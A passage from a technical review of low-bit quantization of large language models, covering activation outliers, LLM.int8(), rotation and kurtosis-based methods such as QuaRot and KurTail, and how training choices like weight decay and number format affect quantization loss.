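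Mixed-precision decomposition splits the multiplication in two. LLM.int8() scans the activation matrix and marks every column that contains a value with a magnitude above 6. It multiplies those columns by the matching rows of the weight matrix at 16 bits. It quantizes everything else to 8 bits with vector-wise steps, multiplies the integers, restores the result and adds the two parts:

output ≈ Σ over outlier dimensions (activation × weight, at 16 bits) + activation step × weight step × Σ over the other dimensions (integer activation × integer weight).

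In the example, removing dimension 2 leaves 1.4 as the largest magnitude in token A's row, so the step falls from 0.46 to 0.011. The ordinary dimensions then contribute −0.0904 instead of 0.00.

The extra memory is small, because models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most seven outlier dimensions. BLOOM-176B needed 1.96 times less memory than at 16 bits. LLM.int8() can be slower than 16-bit multiplication, especially for small models. In a benchmark of one feed-forward layer, it ran at 0.14 times the speed of 16-bit multiplication for the smallest GPT-3 size, 0.86 times for 6.7B and 1.81 times for 175B. Generating a token with BLOOM-176B on eight GPUs took 253 milliseconds, compared with 239 at 16 bits. But the 8-bit model also fit on three GPUs, where a token took 247 milliseconds.

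### The 125M model

The smallest model in the perplexity table has the largest increase in perplexity. Per-tensor absmax quantization raises the 125M model's perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76, or by 242%. Models can therefore degrade under 8-bit quantization well before they reach several billion parameters.

This still fits the idea that outliers stretch the quantization grid. The model has two outlier dimensions, and a quarter of the values in the more common dimension are −40 or lower, as extreme as the typical outlier in the 6.7B model. These dimensions affect only a quarter of the layers, but the step size in per-tensor quantization depends on the value with the largest magnitude, however rare it is.

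With vector-wise steps, decomposition reduces perplexity from 35.84 to 25.83, close to full precision. With row-wise steps, it reduces perplexity only from 30.93 to 30.76, still 20% above full precision. Both versions treat the activations the same way but differ in how finely they quantize the weights, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the weights. Dettmers and colleagues also concluded that decomposition is not enough without finer steps for the weights. The finer steps matter much less in the larger models, where row-wise quantization with decomposition is within 2% of full precision at 1.3B and 2.7B and practically equal to it at 6.7B and 13B.

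Two of the 125M results are harder to explain. Without decomposition, vector-wise quantization gives a worse perplexity than row-wise quantization, although its grid for the weights is finer. Vector-wise zeropoint quantization, also without decomposition, gives a perplexity of 25.72. For an outlier of −40, the zeropoint grid has a step of 0.17 instead of 0.31, so the small model can apparently tolerate the outliers once the step is about half as large.

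Small models also fail in the GPT-2 experiments of Lee and colleagues. At 8 bits, using one step size per tensor roughly doubled the perplexity of the smallest model, but raised it by only 22% in the 0.3B model and 4% in the 0.7B model. Decomposition reduced the three increases to 13%, 6% and 2%.

They also quantized the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model to 4 bits while keeping the activations at 8. Perplexity rose from 25.19 to 41.64 without decomposition and to 35.43 with it. Separating the activation outliers removed only about two fifths of the increase because it does little to reduce the error from rounding the weights.

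### Channel-wise outliers and massive activations

Researchers now distinguish two kinds of activation outlier. Channel-wise outliers, which Dettmers and colleagues described, are hidden dimensions whose values are large for nearly every token. Massive activations, also called massive outliers or spikes, are far larger values that occur only at particular tokens in particular dimensions. By a common definition from 2024, an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

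A massive activation coarsens the quantization grid only for its own token if each token has its own step size, but for the whole text if all tokens share one. A channel-wise outlier does damage in both cases. LLM.int8() is therefore most useful against channel-wise outliers, since a separate step size for each token already limits the effect of a massive activation to that token.

*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) maps both kinds of outlier in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. The feed-forward part of each block expands the hidden vector with "up" and "gate" projections, then shrinks it with a "down" projection. Channel-wise outliers appeared mainly at the inputs to the attention, up and gate projections. Massive activations appeared almost only at the inputs to the down projections, with values above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. Dettmers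 and colleagues had left this part of the network out of their outlier analysis because they had found no outlier features there.

Czakó and colleagues then quantized weights and activations to 4 bits, using one step size per token for the activations. In most layers, the output error had a correlation above 0.97 with how unevenly the activations were spread across hidden dimensions. The exceptions included the down projections with massive activations, where the error was lower than expected from the unevenness because only a few tokens were affected. The experiment used one model and a 128-token sample, and it measured errors in individual layers rather than perplexity.

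#### How massive activations arise and disappear

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models to a feed-forward block near the start of the network. The residual stream, the running sum that every block adds to, carries them through the middle layers without any block creating them again. The last layers add values of the opposite sign that nearly cancel them. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest early value averages −1,211, and the last two layers add 415 and 824 in the same dimension.

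*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this pattern for 24 recent open models, each run on 5,000 text samples. In 22 of them, the largest activation was in the residual stream, and 20 had activations that met the definition of massive. The maxima ranged from a few hundred or less in some of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Larger models usually had larger maxima within a family, but the differences between families were much greater, so size alone does not determine the maximum.

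The same researchers quantized activations to 8 bits with one step per tensor in eight of the models. At the layer with the largest activations, most models with medium or high maxima had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10–14 decibels. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile reduced this to 0.2–0.4 decibels. The large values account for most of the signal at such a layer, so clipping them makes the error almost as large as the signal. The ratio is a poor measure of the error in the ordinary activations, and the researchers did not measure how clipping affected the models' predictions.

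Massive activations appear to have a function. Attention probabilities must add up to one, so when no earlier token is useful, many models direct most of the attention to one uninformative token, called an attention sink. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, found that massive activations mark these tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, normalization turns the activations of a sink token into nearly the same vector for every input. Later computations make that vector attract attention while adding almost nothing to the output. The model needs the vector but performed as well when the researchers replaced it with a precomputed average, so the vector's small variations between texts carry no useful information.

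Removing massive activations has had contradictory effects. Raman and colleagues set them to zero at the output of the feed-forward block in LLaMA3.2-3B, and perplexity rose from 5.6 to more than a million. Setting them to zero one step earlier, at the input to the down projection, raised perplexity only to 6.2, even though it also reduced the largest output from 328 to 24. It is unclear why the two results differ so much. In GPT-2, neither change had much effect.

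#### How channel-wise outliers arise and persist

Channel-wise outliers have a different origin. Before each attention and feed-forward part, the network normalizes its activations and then multiplies each hidden dimension by a learned factor. Raman and colleagues found that channel-wise outliers first appear at this step, and that the learned factors create most of them. Replacing the most extreme factors with the average reduced the number of outlier dimensions but made the model worse. In LLaMA3.2-3B, replacing the factors more than four standard deviations from the mean raised perplexity from 7.8 to 11.4, while replacing the same number of random factors raised it to 7.9. As in the 2022 experiments, changing a few specific dimensions did far more damage than changing random ones, although replacing factors did less damage than setting activations to zero.

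The outliers also grow with depth in the BERT-base model that Kaliaperumal examined. Kurtosis (without subtracting 3) rises from 9 at the input to 271 in the eleventh layer, and the share of total squared activation held by the top 1% of dimensions rises from 15% to 55%. Using three groups, each with its own quantization step, recovered only part of this model's accuracy. Four groups gave 86.18%, close to the original, while two gave 49.46%, about the level of guessing.

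*OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently outliers stay in the same dimensions. It divided the hidden dimensions of Qwen3-8B into small groups and recorded which dimension held the largest outlier in each group for each token. At the inputs to attention, the most common dimension held the largest outlier for 60–80% of the tokens that had an outlier. The share was 60–70% at the up and gate projections, 40–50% at the attention output projection, and 20–35% at the down projection. For the down projection, a fixed list of outlier dimensions would therefore miss most of the outliers.

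In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in a 4-bit format and found that the outliers moved between dimensions in the first few thousand steps, then stayed in a small fixed set. Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one, also have both kinds of outlier. According to *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025), their massive activations affect more tokens, which makes clipping and rescaling less effective.

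### Separating outliers at 4 bits

Newer methods keep the basic idea of LLM.int8() but are designed to find the outliers faster. LLM.int8() has to scan the activations for outliers before each multiplication, and *OASIS* (2025) identifies this scan as a significant source of delay. According to *W4A4 Quantization for Inference on Wan2.2-I2V-A14B* (2026), MixQ reduces this delay by predicting the outlier dimensions from the previous token, which works because they rarely change from one token to the next.

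Other methods choose which dimensions to protect in advance. Rakka and colleagues describe QUIK, which uses a calibration sample to select the columns to protect and moves them to the end of the weight matrix. GPTQ quantizes the other columns to 4 bits and pushes the accumulated rounding error into the protected columns, which stay at 16 bits and can absorb it. QUIK keeps the more sensitive down projections at 8 bits.

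Lee and colleagues' method, MUXQ, avoids 16-bit arithmetic. It finds outlier columns with the same threshold of 6, divides them by 4 and quantizes them with the rest. A second small multiplication then adds the missing three quarters. MUXQ is less accurate than 16-bit separation. With 6-bit activations in the 0.3B GPT-2 model, perplexity was 802 with no outlier handling, 38.2 with MUXQ and 25.0 with LLM.int8(), compared with 18.5 at 16 bits.

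*Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) also avoids 16-bit columns by splitting each persistent outlier dimension into a fixed level, shared by all tokens, and the variation around it. The variation is much smaller than the level, so it can be quantized on a finer grid. InsertQuant, by Chen, Lee and colleagues, applies a similar idea to massive activations. It sets the activations of sink tokens to zero before the down projection and inserts stored vectors in later layers to restore the activations' effect on attention.

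OSC, from Huawei, handles outliers separately so that it can quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits. It uses the MXFP4 format, in which each group of 32 numbers shares one step size. A calibration run on three sequences of 512 tokens picks the dimension in each group that most often contains the largest outlier. During inference, OSC multiplies that dimension at 16 bits and quantizes the other 31. Outliers in the inputs to the down projections are too scattered for a fixed list, so OSC keeps those inputs at 8 bits.

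Zhang and colleagues compared average accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.75 | 83.84 |
| 4-bit, no protection | 73.66 | 81.35 |
| 4-bit, down projections at 8 bits | 76.17 | 81.99 |
| OSC: also separates outlier dimensions | 77.56 | 82.72 |
| Same, but finds outliers at run time | 77.45 | 83.02 |

For the 8B model, OSC recovers 3.9 of the 6.1 points lost, 2.5 from the extra precision in the down projections and 1.4 from separating outlier dimensions elsewhere. The fixed list does about as well as finding outliers at run time. Using a model of the hardware rather than full runs, the researchers estimate that OSC is 1.78 times as fast as 8-bit multiplication for large batches.

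Even with its outliers separated, the 8B model remains 2.2 points below its 16-bit accuracy. Some of this loss may come from outliers that the fixed list misses, but finding them at run time does not reduce it. The GPT-2 results are similar. In the smallest model, LLM.int8() with vector-wise steps matched 16-bit perplexity almost exactly with 8-bit activations, but its perplexity was 21% higher than at 16 bits with 5-bit activations.

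## Heavy tails in the weights and methods that flatten them

Some of the loss from 4-bit quantization remains after the activation outliers are separated, and part of that comes from rounding the weights. Weights also have extreme values, though much milder ones, and several methods try to shrink them by flattening the distribution.

### How heavy the tails are

A distribution has heavy tails if values far from the mean are more common than in a normal distribution, which gives it a positive excess kurtosis. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) reports the excess kurtosis of the weights in five Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It gives a separate value for each of the seven kinds of weight matrix in a block: the query, key, value and output projections of the attention part, and the gate, up and down projections of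 the feed-forward part. All 35 values lie between 0.7 and 6.1. The last column of the table gives the average after a Hadamard rotation, a transformation that spreads each outlier over many weights.

| Model | Lowest projection | Highest projection | Average | Average after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1.8 (down) | 6.1 (output) | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.9 (value) | 2.9 (down) | 2.1 | 0.9 |
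| Qwen 7B | 0.8 (up) | 5.5 (gate) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.7 (value) | 3.0 (query) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.8 (value) | 2.8 (up) | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The weight tails do not get heavier as the models grow, and the smallest model has the highest average kurtosis. Dettmers and colleagues, by contrast, found more activation outliers in larger models. Some of the kurtosis may also come from rows with different scales, which a separate step size for each row handles well.

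Radhakrishnan, Mohan and Sachdeva (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Companding Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared the weights of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the normal, Laplace and logistic distributions. The logistic has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, between those of the other two. They sampled a million weights from each matrix and measured how far the sample's quantiles lay from those of each distribution. The logistic fitted best in 109 of 192 Llama matrices and 111 of 168 Qwen matrices. The normal fitted best in 77 Llama and 47 Qwen matrices, and the Laplace in 6 and 10.

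These tails have a modest effect on the grid. The next table lists typical 4-bit error variances for weights with a standard deviation of 1, on a grid that runs from the smallest weight to the largest.

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | 128 weights per step | 1,000,000 weights per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Logistic | 1.2 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.017 | 0.14 |

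When weights are quantized in groups of 128, a logistic or Laplace distribution gives an error 30–70% larger than a normal distribution does. When a million weights share one step size, the error is roughly three to four times as large.

Activations are far more extreme than weights. *Adaptive Layer-Wise Transformations for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (Pham, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which activations in certain channels lay 10 to 100 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the input. Among 4,096 values, a single one 50 standard deviations from the mean adds 50⁴ / 4,096, or about 1,500, to the kurtosis. Activation kurtosis reached 271 in the BERT-base model that Kaliaperumal examined.

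### Outliers scattered along the row

*ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) counts far more weights as outliers, namely the 5% with the largest magnitudes in each row. In Llama2-7B these weights took up about half of the range. Halving the range would give the same step size with one bit fewer, so a grid that covers the whole row uses about one bit to cover 5% of the weights. This can happen without heavy tails. In a row of 4,096 normally distributed weights, the range is about 7.2 standard deviations wide and the middle 95% of the weights cover about 3.9 of those, so the 5% with the largest magnitudes take up 46% of the range.

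The researchers then divided each row into groups of 256 consecutive weights and tested whether these outliers were spread evenly over the groups. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected an even spread in about 3% of the rows, no more than chance would produce. The attention output projections were the exception, with rejection rates of 62% in Llama2-7B and 95% in Llama3-8B.

When these outliers, 5% of the weights, are scattered evenly, a group of 128 weights contains 6.4 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%. Even with groups of 16, more than half contain at least one. Li, Hanna and colleagues conclude that small groups have limited benefit.

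That conclusion applies to the common, moderate outliers but not to the rare extreme ones, which grouping does isolate. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *OSAQ* that plain rounding of LLaMA2-7B to 3 bits gave a perplexity of 539 with one step size per row and 6.66 with groups of 128 weights, compared with 5.47 at 16 bits. A few extreme weights can therefore ruin a model whose weights are mostly close to normal.

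ICQuant gives the outliers and the remaining weights separate grids with the same number of bits. It records which weights are outliers by storing the distance from each outlier to the next as a 6-bit number. With 5% of the weights as outliers, this adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 bits per weight, or 0.31 including the occasional gap that is too long for 6 bits. A yes-or-no flag would add 1 bit per weight.

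At about 3.3 bits per weight, the squared error was roughly a quarter of that from plain 3-bit rounding, as expected from halving the range. In the researchers' comparison of methods at 2.2 to 2.3 bits per weight, Llama2-7B had a perplexity of 7.21 with ICQuant, 9.62 with OmniQuant (which uses groups of 64 and learned clipping), and 10.79 with SqueezeLLM (which keeps outliers at 16 bits).

#### Do the tails matter to the model?

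Li, Hanna and colleagues also estimated how strongly the loss depends on individual weights in two example rows of Llama2-7B. Weights in the tails mattered less than weights near the centre. By contrast, removing activation outliers can make a model collapse.

But coarse rounding of the tails can still do a great deal of damage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced 4-bit grid with one that follows the logistic curve, with points close together near zero and far apart in the tails. The weight error was lower than with AWQ, yet perplexity was worse:

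| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.14 | 6.85 |
| AWQ, evenly spaced grid | 6.53 | 7.43 |
| Logistic grid | 15.75 | 7.76 |
| Mixture of the two grids | 8.48 | 7.55 |

Their formula puts the outermost of the 16 grid points only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, so a weight at 4 standard deviations is rounded with an error of more than 2 standard deviations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the worse perplexity to such weights, some of which are important to the model. The mixture extends further into the tails and removes most of the perplexity increase in Llama.

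### Why a uniform distribution suits an even grid

An evenly spaced grid suits evenly spread numbers, because every grid point then represents about as many values as any other. Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quantization*, developed this idea into a theory and a training method. They define the sensitivity of a distribution as the increase in its average squared error when the step differs from the best one by a small amount ε:

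sensitivity = |error(best step ± ε) − error(best step)|.

For small ε this is about ε² / 2 times the second derivative of the error with respect to the step. If the weights are uniform between −a and a, and the grid has M bits and does not extend past a, the error is

error = (a − 2^(M−1) × step)³ / 3a + 2^M × step³ / 24a.

The first term is the clipping error and the second is the rounding error. The best grid ends very close to a. Shkolnik and colleagues treat it as ending exactly there, which makes the clipping term zero and gives a sensitivity of ε² / 4. Their main theorem is that the uniform distribution has a lower sensitivity than a normal distribution. It does not cover other distributions.

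The approximation hides a weakness. The errors below come from the full formulas at 4 bits, with a grid of 16 intervals and distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution | Best step | Step 20% too large | Step 20% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0035 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 |
| Normal | 0.0105 | 0.0126 | 0.0155 |

The uniform distribution's clearest advantage over the normal is at the best step, where its error is only a third as large. Its error is also lower when the step is too large. But if the step is 20% too small, the normal distribution has slightly lower error, because the grid is then too narrow and clips many of the uniform distribution's values, which are as common near the ends as in the middle.

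### Training towards a uniform distribution

The training method, KURE (short for kurtosis regularization), adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average over layers of (kurtosis − 1.8)².

Kurtosis here is defined without subtracting 3, so the target of 1.8 is the kurtosis of a uniform distribution. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shkolnik and colleagues tested KURE on networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, ResNet-50, in per cent.

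| Precision | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 71.8 | 75.6 |
| 3-bit weights | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| 2-bit weights | 10.3 | 64.2 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| 3-bit weights and activations | 38.4 | 66.5 |

The penalty also made networks less dependent on the exact step size. When the researchers trained a network for a 4-bit grid and then changed the step by 2%, accuracy fell from 68.3% to less than 10%. With the penalty, accuracy fell only modestly.

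They also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with several kurtosis targets, and 1.8 gave the most robust result. This is better evidence than a single comparison because it varies the shape of the distribution in steps. It still doesn't isolate the effect of shape, since each target leads training to different weights, and the loss may rise more steeply around some than others.

#### ERNIE

Zanetti (2021), in *Quantization Aware Training, ERNIE and Kurtosis Regularizer*, tried to apply KURE to ERNIE, a language model similar to BERT, while fine-tuning it for INT8. The penalty was so large that training did not progress, and tuning λ did not help. Most of ERNIE's weight matrices had a kurtosis between 1 and 100, but the second feed-forward matrix in each of its 12 blocks had a much higher one.

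Zanetti reports a kurtosis of 10 million or more for each of these 12 matrices. If each has about 2.4 million weights, as is usual in 12-block models of this kind, that is impossible, because kurtosis cannot exceed the number of values. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but his chart clearly separates the 12 matrices from the rest.

Zanetti then left the 12 matrices out of the penalty and trained the model on a Chinese language-understanding task. INT8 accuracy was 79.8% with the penalty and 78.6% without it. He cautions against generalizing, since he used short training runs on one task. The extreme matrices kept their tails in both runs, so the 1.2-point gain must come from flattening matrices whose tails were already fairly mild.

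### Moving outliers from activations to weights

KURE requires training, whereas other methods transform a trained model so that its full-precision output stays the same but rounding causes less error.

SmoothQuant divides each hidden dimension of the activations by a fixed factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. In the token A example from the discussion of LLM.int8(), the activations are 0.9, −58, 0.3 and −1.4 and the weights are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. A factor of 10 for the second dimension changes its activation to −5.8 and its weight to −1.0, and their product is still 5.8. The 8-bit step for the activations falls from 0.46 to 0.046, but the largest absolute weight rises from 0.5 to 1.0, so the step for these weights doubles.

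Scaling therefore moves part of the difficulty from the activations to the weights. This works well when the weights have precision to spare, as they do at 8 bits. But according to Pham and colleagues, scaling methods cannot effectively quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits.

### Spreading outliers with a rotation

A rotation mixes the hidden dimensions instead of rescaling them one by one. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix R and the weights W by the transpose of R. The product of R and its transpose is the identity matrix, so

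XW = (XR)(RᵀW),

and the output does not change until rounding begins. *QuaRot* (2024) uses Hadamard matrices for this purpose. All entries of a Hadamard matrix are +1 or −1, apart from a common factor that keeps lengths the same. The smallest useful illustration has four dimensions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Row 2 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
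| Row 3 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Row 4 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Multiplying token A's activations by the first column gives ½ × (0.9 − 58 + 0.3 − 1.4) = −29.1. The second column gives ½ × (0.9 + 58 + 0.3 + 1.4) = 30.3, and the other two give −28.0 and 28.6, so the outlier is now spread over all four dimensions. The weights become 0.45, 0.25, −0.35 and 0.05, and the output is still 5.71.

The rotation reduces the largest magnitude from 58 to 30.3 and the kurtosis (without subtracting 3) from 2.3 to 1.0, the lowest possible value. At 8 bits, the step shrinks from 0.46 to 0.24 and the total squared error falls from 0.026 to 0.008. But at 4 bits, the total squared error rises from 2.9 to 8.4. Without the rotation, the outlier falls exactly on the last grid point and the three small activations round to zero, which adds little error because there are only three of them. Egiazarian and colleagues likewise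 found that flattening the distribution increased the error when only 16 numbers shared a step.

Rotation spreads an outlier much more thinly in real models, which have thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 1/64 instead of ½, so an outlier of 58 shifts each rotated activation by only about 0.9. If the ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1, the largest magnitude falls from 58 to about 4.5 and the 4-bit step from 8.3 to 0.64. Without rotation, the ordinary activations would all round to zero, with an error variance of about 1. Rotation reduces that variance to about 0.034.

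Developers can multiply much of the rotation into the weight matrices in advance, so that part adds no computation at run time. Some rotations inside the attention and feed-forward parts have to run during inference, but with Hadamard matrices they take little computation. *QuaRot* applied the method to the weights, the activations and the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. At 4 bits, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its 16-bit performance on downstream tasks and processed prompts 2.16 times as fast on RTX 3090 GPUs.

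#### Learning the rotation from kurtosis

A Hadamard rotation does not depend on the activations. *KurTail* (Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a rotation that brings the kurtosis of the activations as close as possible to that of a uniform distribution. The method runs the model on about 500 text samples, stores the inputs to the attention and feed-forward parts, and adjusts the rotation for 100 iterations. The optimizer keeps the learned matrix a rotation, so the model's full-precision output does not change. Because the method handles one layer at a time, it needs only a single H100 GPU for Llama-3-70B. SpinQuant, which learns its rotations by reducing the loss of the whole model, needs at least four.

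The next table compares the methods with 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache. GPTQ rounded the weights in every case. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B MMLU | Llama-3-8B perplexity | Llama-3-8B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.5 | 42.1 | 6.1 | 63.2 |
| No rotation | 9,600 | 23.8 | 166.3 | 23.3 |
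| QuaRot | 6.2 | 32.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 |
| SpinQuant | 6.0 | 34.8 | 7.4 | 56.2 |
| KurTail | 5.9 | 32.9 | 7.2 | 57.3 |

Without a rotation, both models score no better than chance on MMLU. Most of the improvement comes from simply using a rotation, even an unlearned one. Learning the rotation adds less, but still about 10 points of MMLU for Llama-3-8B. Perplexity understates the remaining damage. With KurTail, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity only 0.4 above that of its 16-bit version, but it loses more than half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU.

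Akhondzadeh and colleagues also compared the largest activation of each token, which sets the quantization step. At the inputs to attention in Llama-3-8B, KurTail reduced this maximum relative to the unrotated model for 99.7% of tokens, and QuaRot reduced it for 99.4%. KurTail's maximum was smaller than QuaRot's for only 63% of tokens. They also showed that the rotated activations were less sensitive to a wrong step size, especially in the first layer. They did not report kurtosis before and after rotation.

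### Choosing a transformation by kurtosis

A rotation preserves lengths, but any invertible matrix can replace it if the weights are multiplied by the inverse. FlatQuant learns such a matrix, which can stretch dimensions as well as mix them. Pham and colleagues call this an affine transformation, and they asked whether some layers need a rotation and others an affine one.

When LLaMA-2-7B was quantized to 3 bits, perplexity was 7.54 with affine transformations in every layer and 7.99 with rotations in every layer. Across 20 random assignments that gave each type of transformation half the layers, perplexity averaged 7.61, but the best assignment reached 7.26, so it matters which layers get which transformation.

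To find a good assignment, they trained the quantized model with a mixture of both transformations in each layer and kept whichever received the greater mixture weight. They then compared these choices with the excess kurtosis of each layer's weights. Feed-forward layers with high kurtosis mostly received rotations, as one would expect if rotations help by spreading outliers, but attention layers with high kurtosis more often received affine transformations.

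A simple rule based on kurtosis alone, with this reversal built in, agreed with the search in 28 of 32 layers. It took 4 hours instead of 11 and gave almost the same 3-bit perplexity, 7.22 instead of 7.18. At 4 bits, Pham and colleagues report the following perplexities:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.47 | 4.88 | 6.14 |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 5.40 | 8.16 |
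| FlatQuant | 5.78 | 5.11 | 6.90 |
| Choice by kurtosis | 5.61 | 4.97 | 6.89 |

The improvement over FlatQuant is consistent but small, and almost absent in LLaMA-3-8B. The researchers' own tests suggest that kurtosis plays a minor part in attention layers. With 4-bit weights and activations and a 2-bit KV cache, perplexity rose from 7.05 to 7.22 when rotations were applied to mostly high-kurtosis attention layers instead of mostly low-kurtosis ones. Increasing the share of attention layers that received rotations from 10% to 90% lowered perplexity from 7.41 to 6.77.

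The reversal is the more serious problem for the kurtosis explanation. If layers benefited from rotation because of heavy tails, heavy tails should have the same effect in both kinds of layer. The rule works because Pham and colleagues fitted its direction separately for each kind on LLaMA-2-7B, and they note that it may need retuning for other model families.

### What a gain from rotation proves

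The gains from rotation are large. A model that fails at 4 bits can work at 4 bits after a rotation that leaves its full-precision output unchanged. The damage therefore depends on how the numbers are arranged on the grid as well as on what the model computes. But a rotation changes at least three things at once. It lowers the largest value (which sets the quantization step), lowers the kurtosis, and changes which hidden dimensions the error falls on.

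In the 4-bit example with token A, the rotation changes the direction of the error. Without the rotation, the outlier of −58 was exact and all the error fell on the other three activations. Rounding in the rotated form and rotating back gives 2.2, −58.4, −2.2 and −2.2, so the outlier now has an error too. If the model depends more on some dimensions than on others, this redistribution can help or hurt even when the total error stays the same.

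The comparison between KurTail and SpinQuant is the best evidence that kurtosis is at least a useful target. KurTail, which chooses its rotation without using the model's loss, did about as well as SpinQuant, which trains its rotation to reduce that loss. But KurTail's procedure for lowering kurtosis also lowers the maximum for most tokens, and the smaller quantization step alone could explain the result.

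Rotating the weights gives less consistent results. In the 3-bit tests of Li, Hanna and colleagues, it greatly reduced the error in the first block, where some matrices have extremely large outliers, but did little in later blocks, where the weights were already close to normally distributed. Babaoglu and colleagues found that rotating the weights lowered perplexity in nearly all of their models, with Gemma-2B at 3 bits as an exception. Their method represents each group of eight weights as a sum of vectors from learned lists, not as points on an evenly spaced grid, so a smaller step cannot explain the gain.

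OSAQ comes closer to changing the range of the weights alone. It adds a correction to each weight matrix instead of multiplying it by another matrix. Li, Dong and colleagues use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to find directions in which the weights can move with almost no effect on the loss. They combine these directions into the correction that best shrinks the largest weights in each row. The correction requires no changes to other layers and no extra computation at run time.

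For LLaMA2-7B, the correction barely changed the 16-bit model's perplexity, from 5.47 to 5.52. With 3-bit GPTQ and one step per row, it lowered perplexity from 8.37 to 6.75. With groups of 128, where a large weight affects fewer others, it lowered perplexity only from 6.29 to 6.07. This is consistent with the correction working by shrinking the step. The perplexity of corrected GPTQ with one step per row was still well above that of the 16-bit model, and also above that of uncorrected GPTQ with groups of 128.

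## How training creates outliers and how it can prevent them

Rotation, rescaling and weight corrections all rearrange the outliers in a model that has already been trained. A more direct test of the outlier explanation is to train a model so that it forms fewer or milder outliers, then quantize it by plain rounding. Several groups have done this since 2023. Their quantized models usually perform better, often much better, but most of the experiments also change things other than the outliers.

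### Model size or training recipe

Dettmers and colleagues found more and larger outliers in larger models, which suggested that size was the cause of poor quantization. But at INT8, OPT-175B lost much of its accuracy, while BLOOM-176B, which is about the same size, lost little. The two models differ in architecture, data and training, so Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained a series of models with 6 billion parameters, changing one training choice at a time.

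The experiments varied four training choices: weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout and the 16-bit number format. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Gradient clipping scales down an update when the gradient, the vector of slopes used to compute it, is too long. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero during training. Of the two number formats, fp16 uses 5 bits for the exponent and bf16 uses 8, so bf16 covers a far wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

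After 75,000 training steps, they quantized weights and activations to 8 bits, with one step size per token and one per weight column, and measured the average change in score over eight language tasks:

| Choice varied | Held fixed | Change in score at INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 / 0.01 / 0.001 | No clipping | −0.09% / −0.26% / −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping on / off | Weight decay 0.001 | +0.41% / −1.36% |
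| Dropout 0 / 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.8 | Weight decay 0.1, clipping on | +0.32% / +0.31% / −0.27% / −0.57% |
| bf16 / fp16 | Weight decay 0.1, clipping on | +0.32% / −0.76% |
| bf16 / fp16 | Weight decay 0.01, clipping on | +0.77% / −1.73% |

Stronger weight decay helped only in the runs without clipping. With clipping and bf16, weight decay of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave changes of +0.32%, +0.77% and +0.41%, with no trend. The number format had a more consistent effect, and fp16 did worse by between one and two and a half points at both settings. All of these effects are small, and differences of a few tenths of a percent may be noise.

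The researchers then trained a model with 52 billion parameters using weight decay of 0.1, clipping, bf16 and no dropout. They report its average loss at INT8 as 0.26% in one place and 0.24% in another, and a gain of 0.08% in a third. All three figures are negligible next to the 42% that OPT-66B lost in the tests of Dettmers and colleagues, so size alone does not make a model hard to quantize. The 52B model lost 3.6% when only its weights were rounded to 4 bits.

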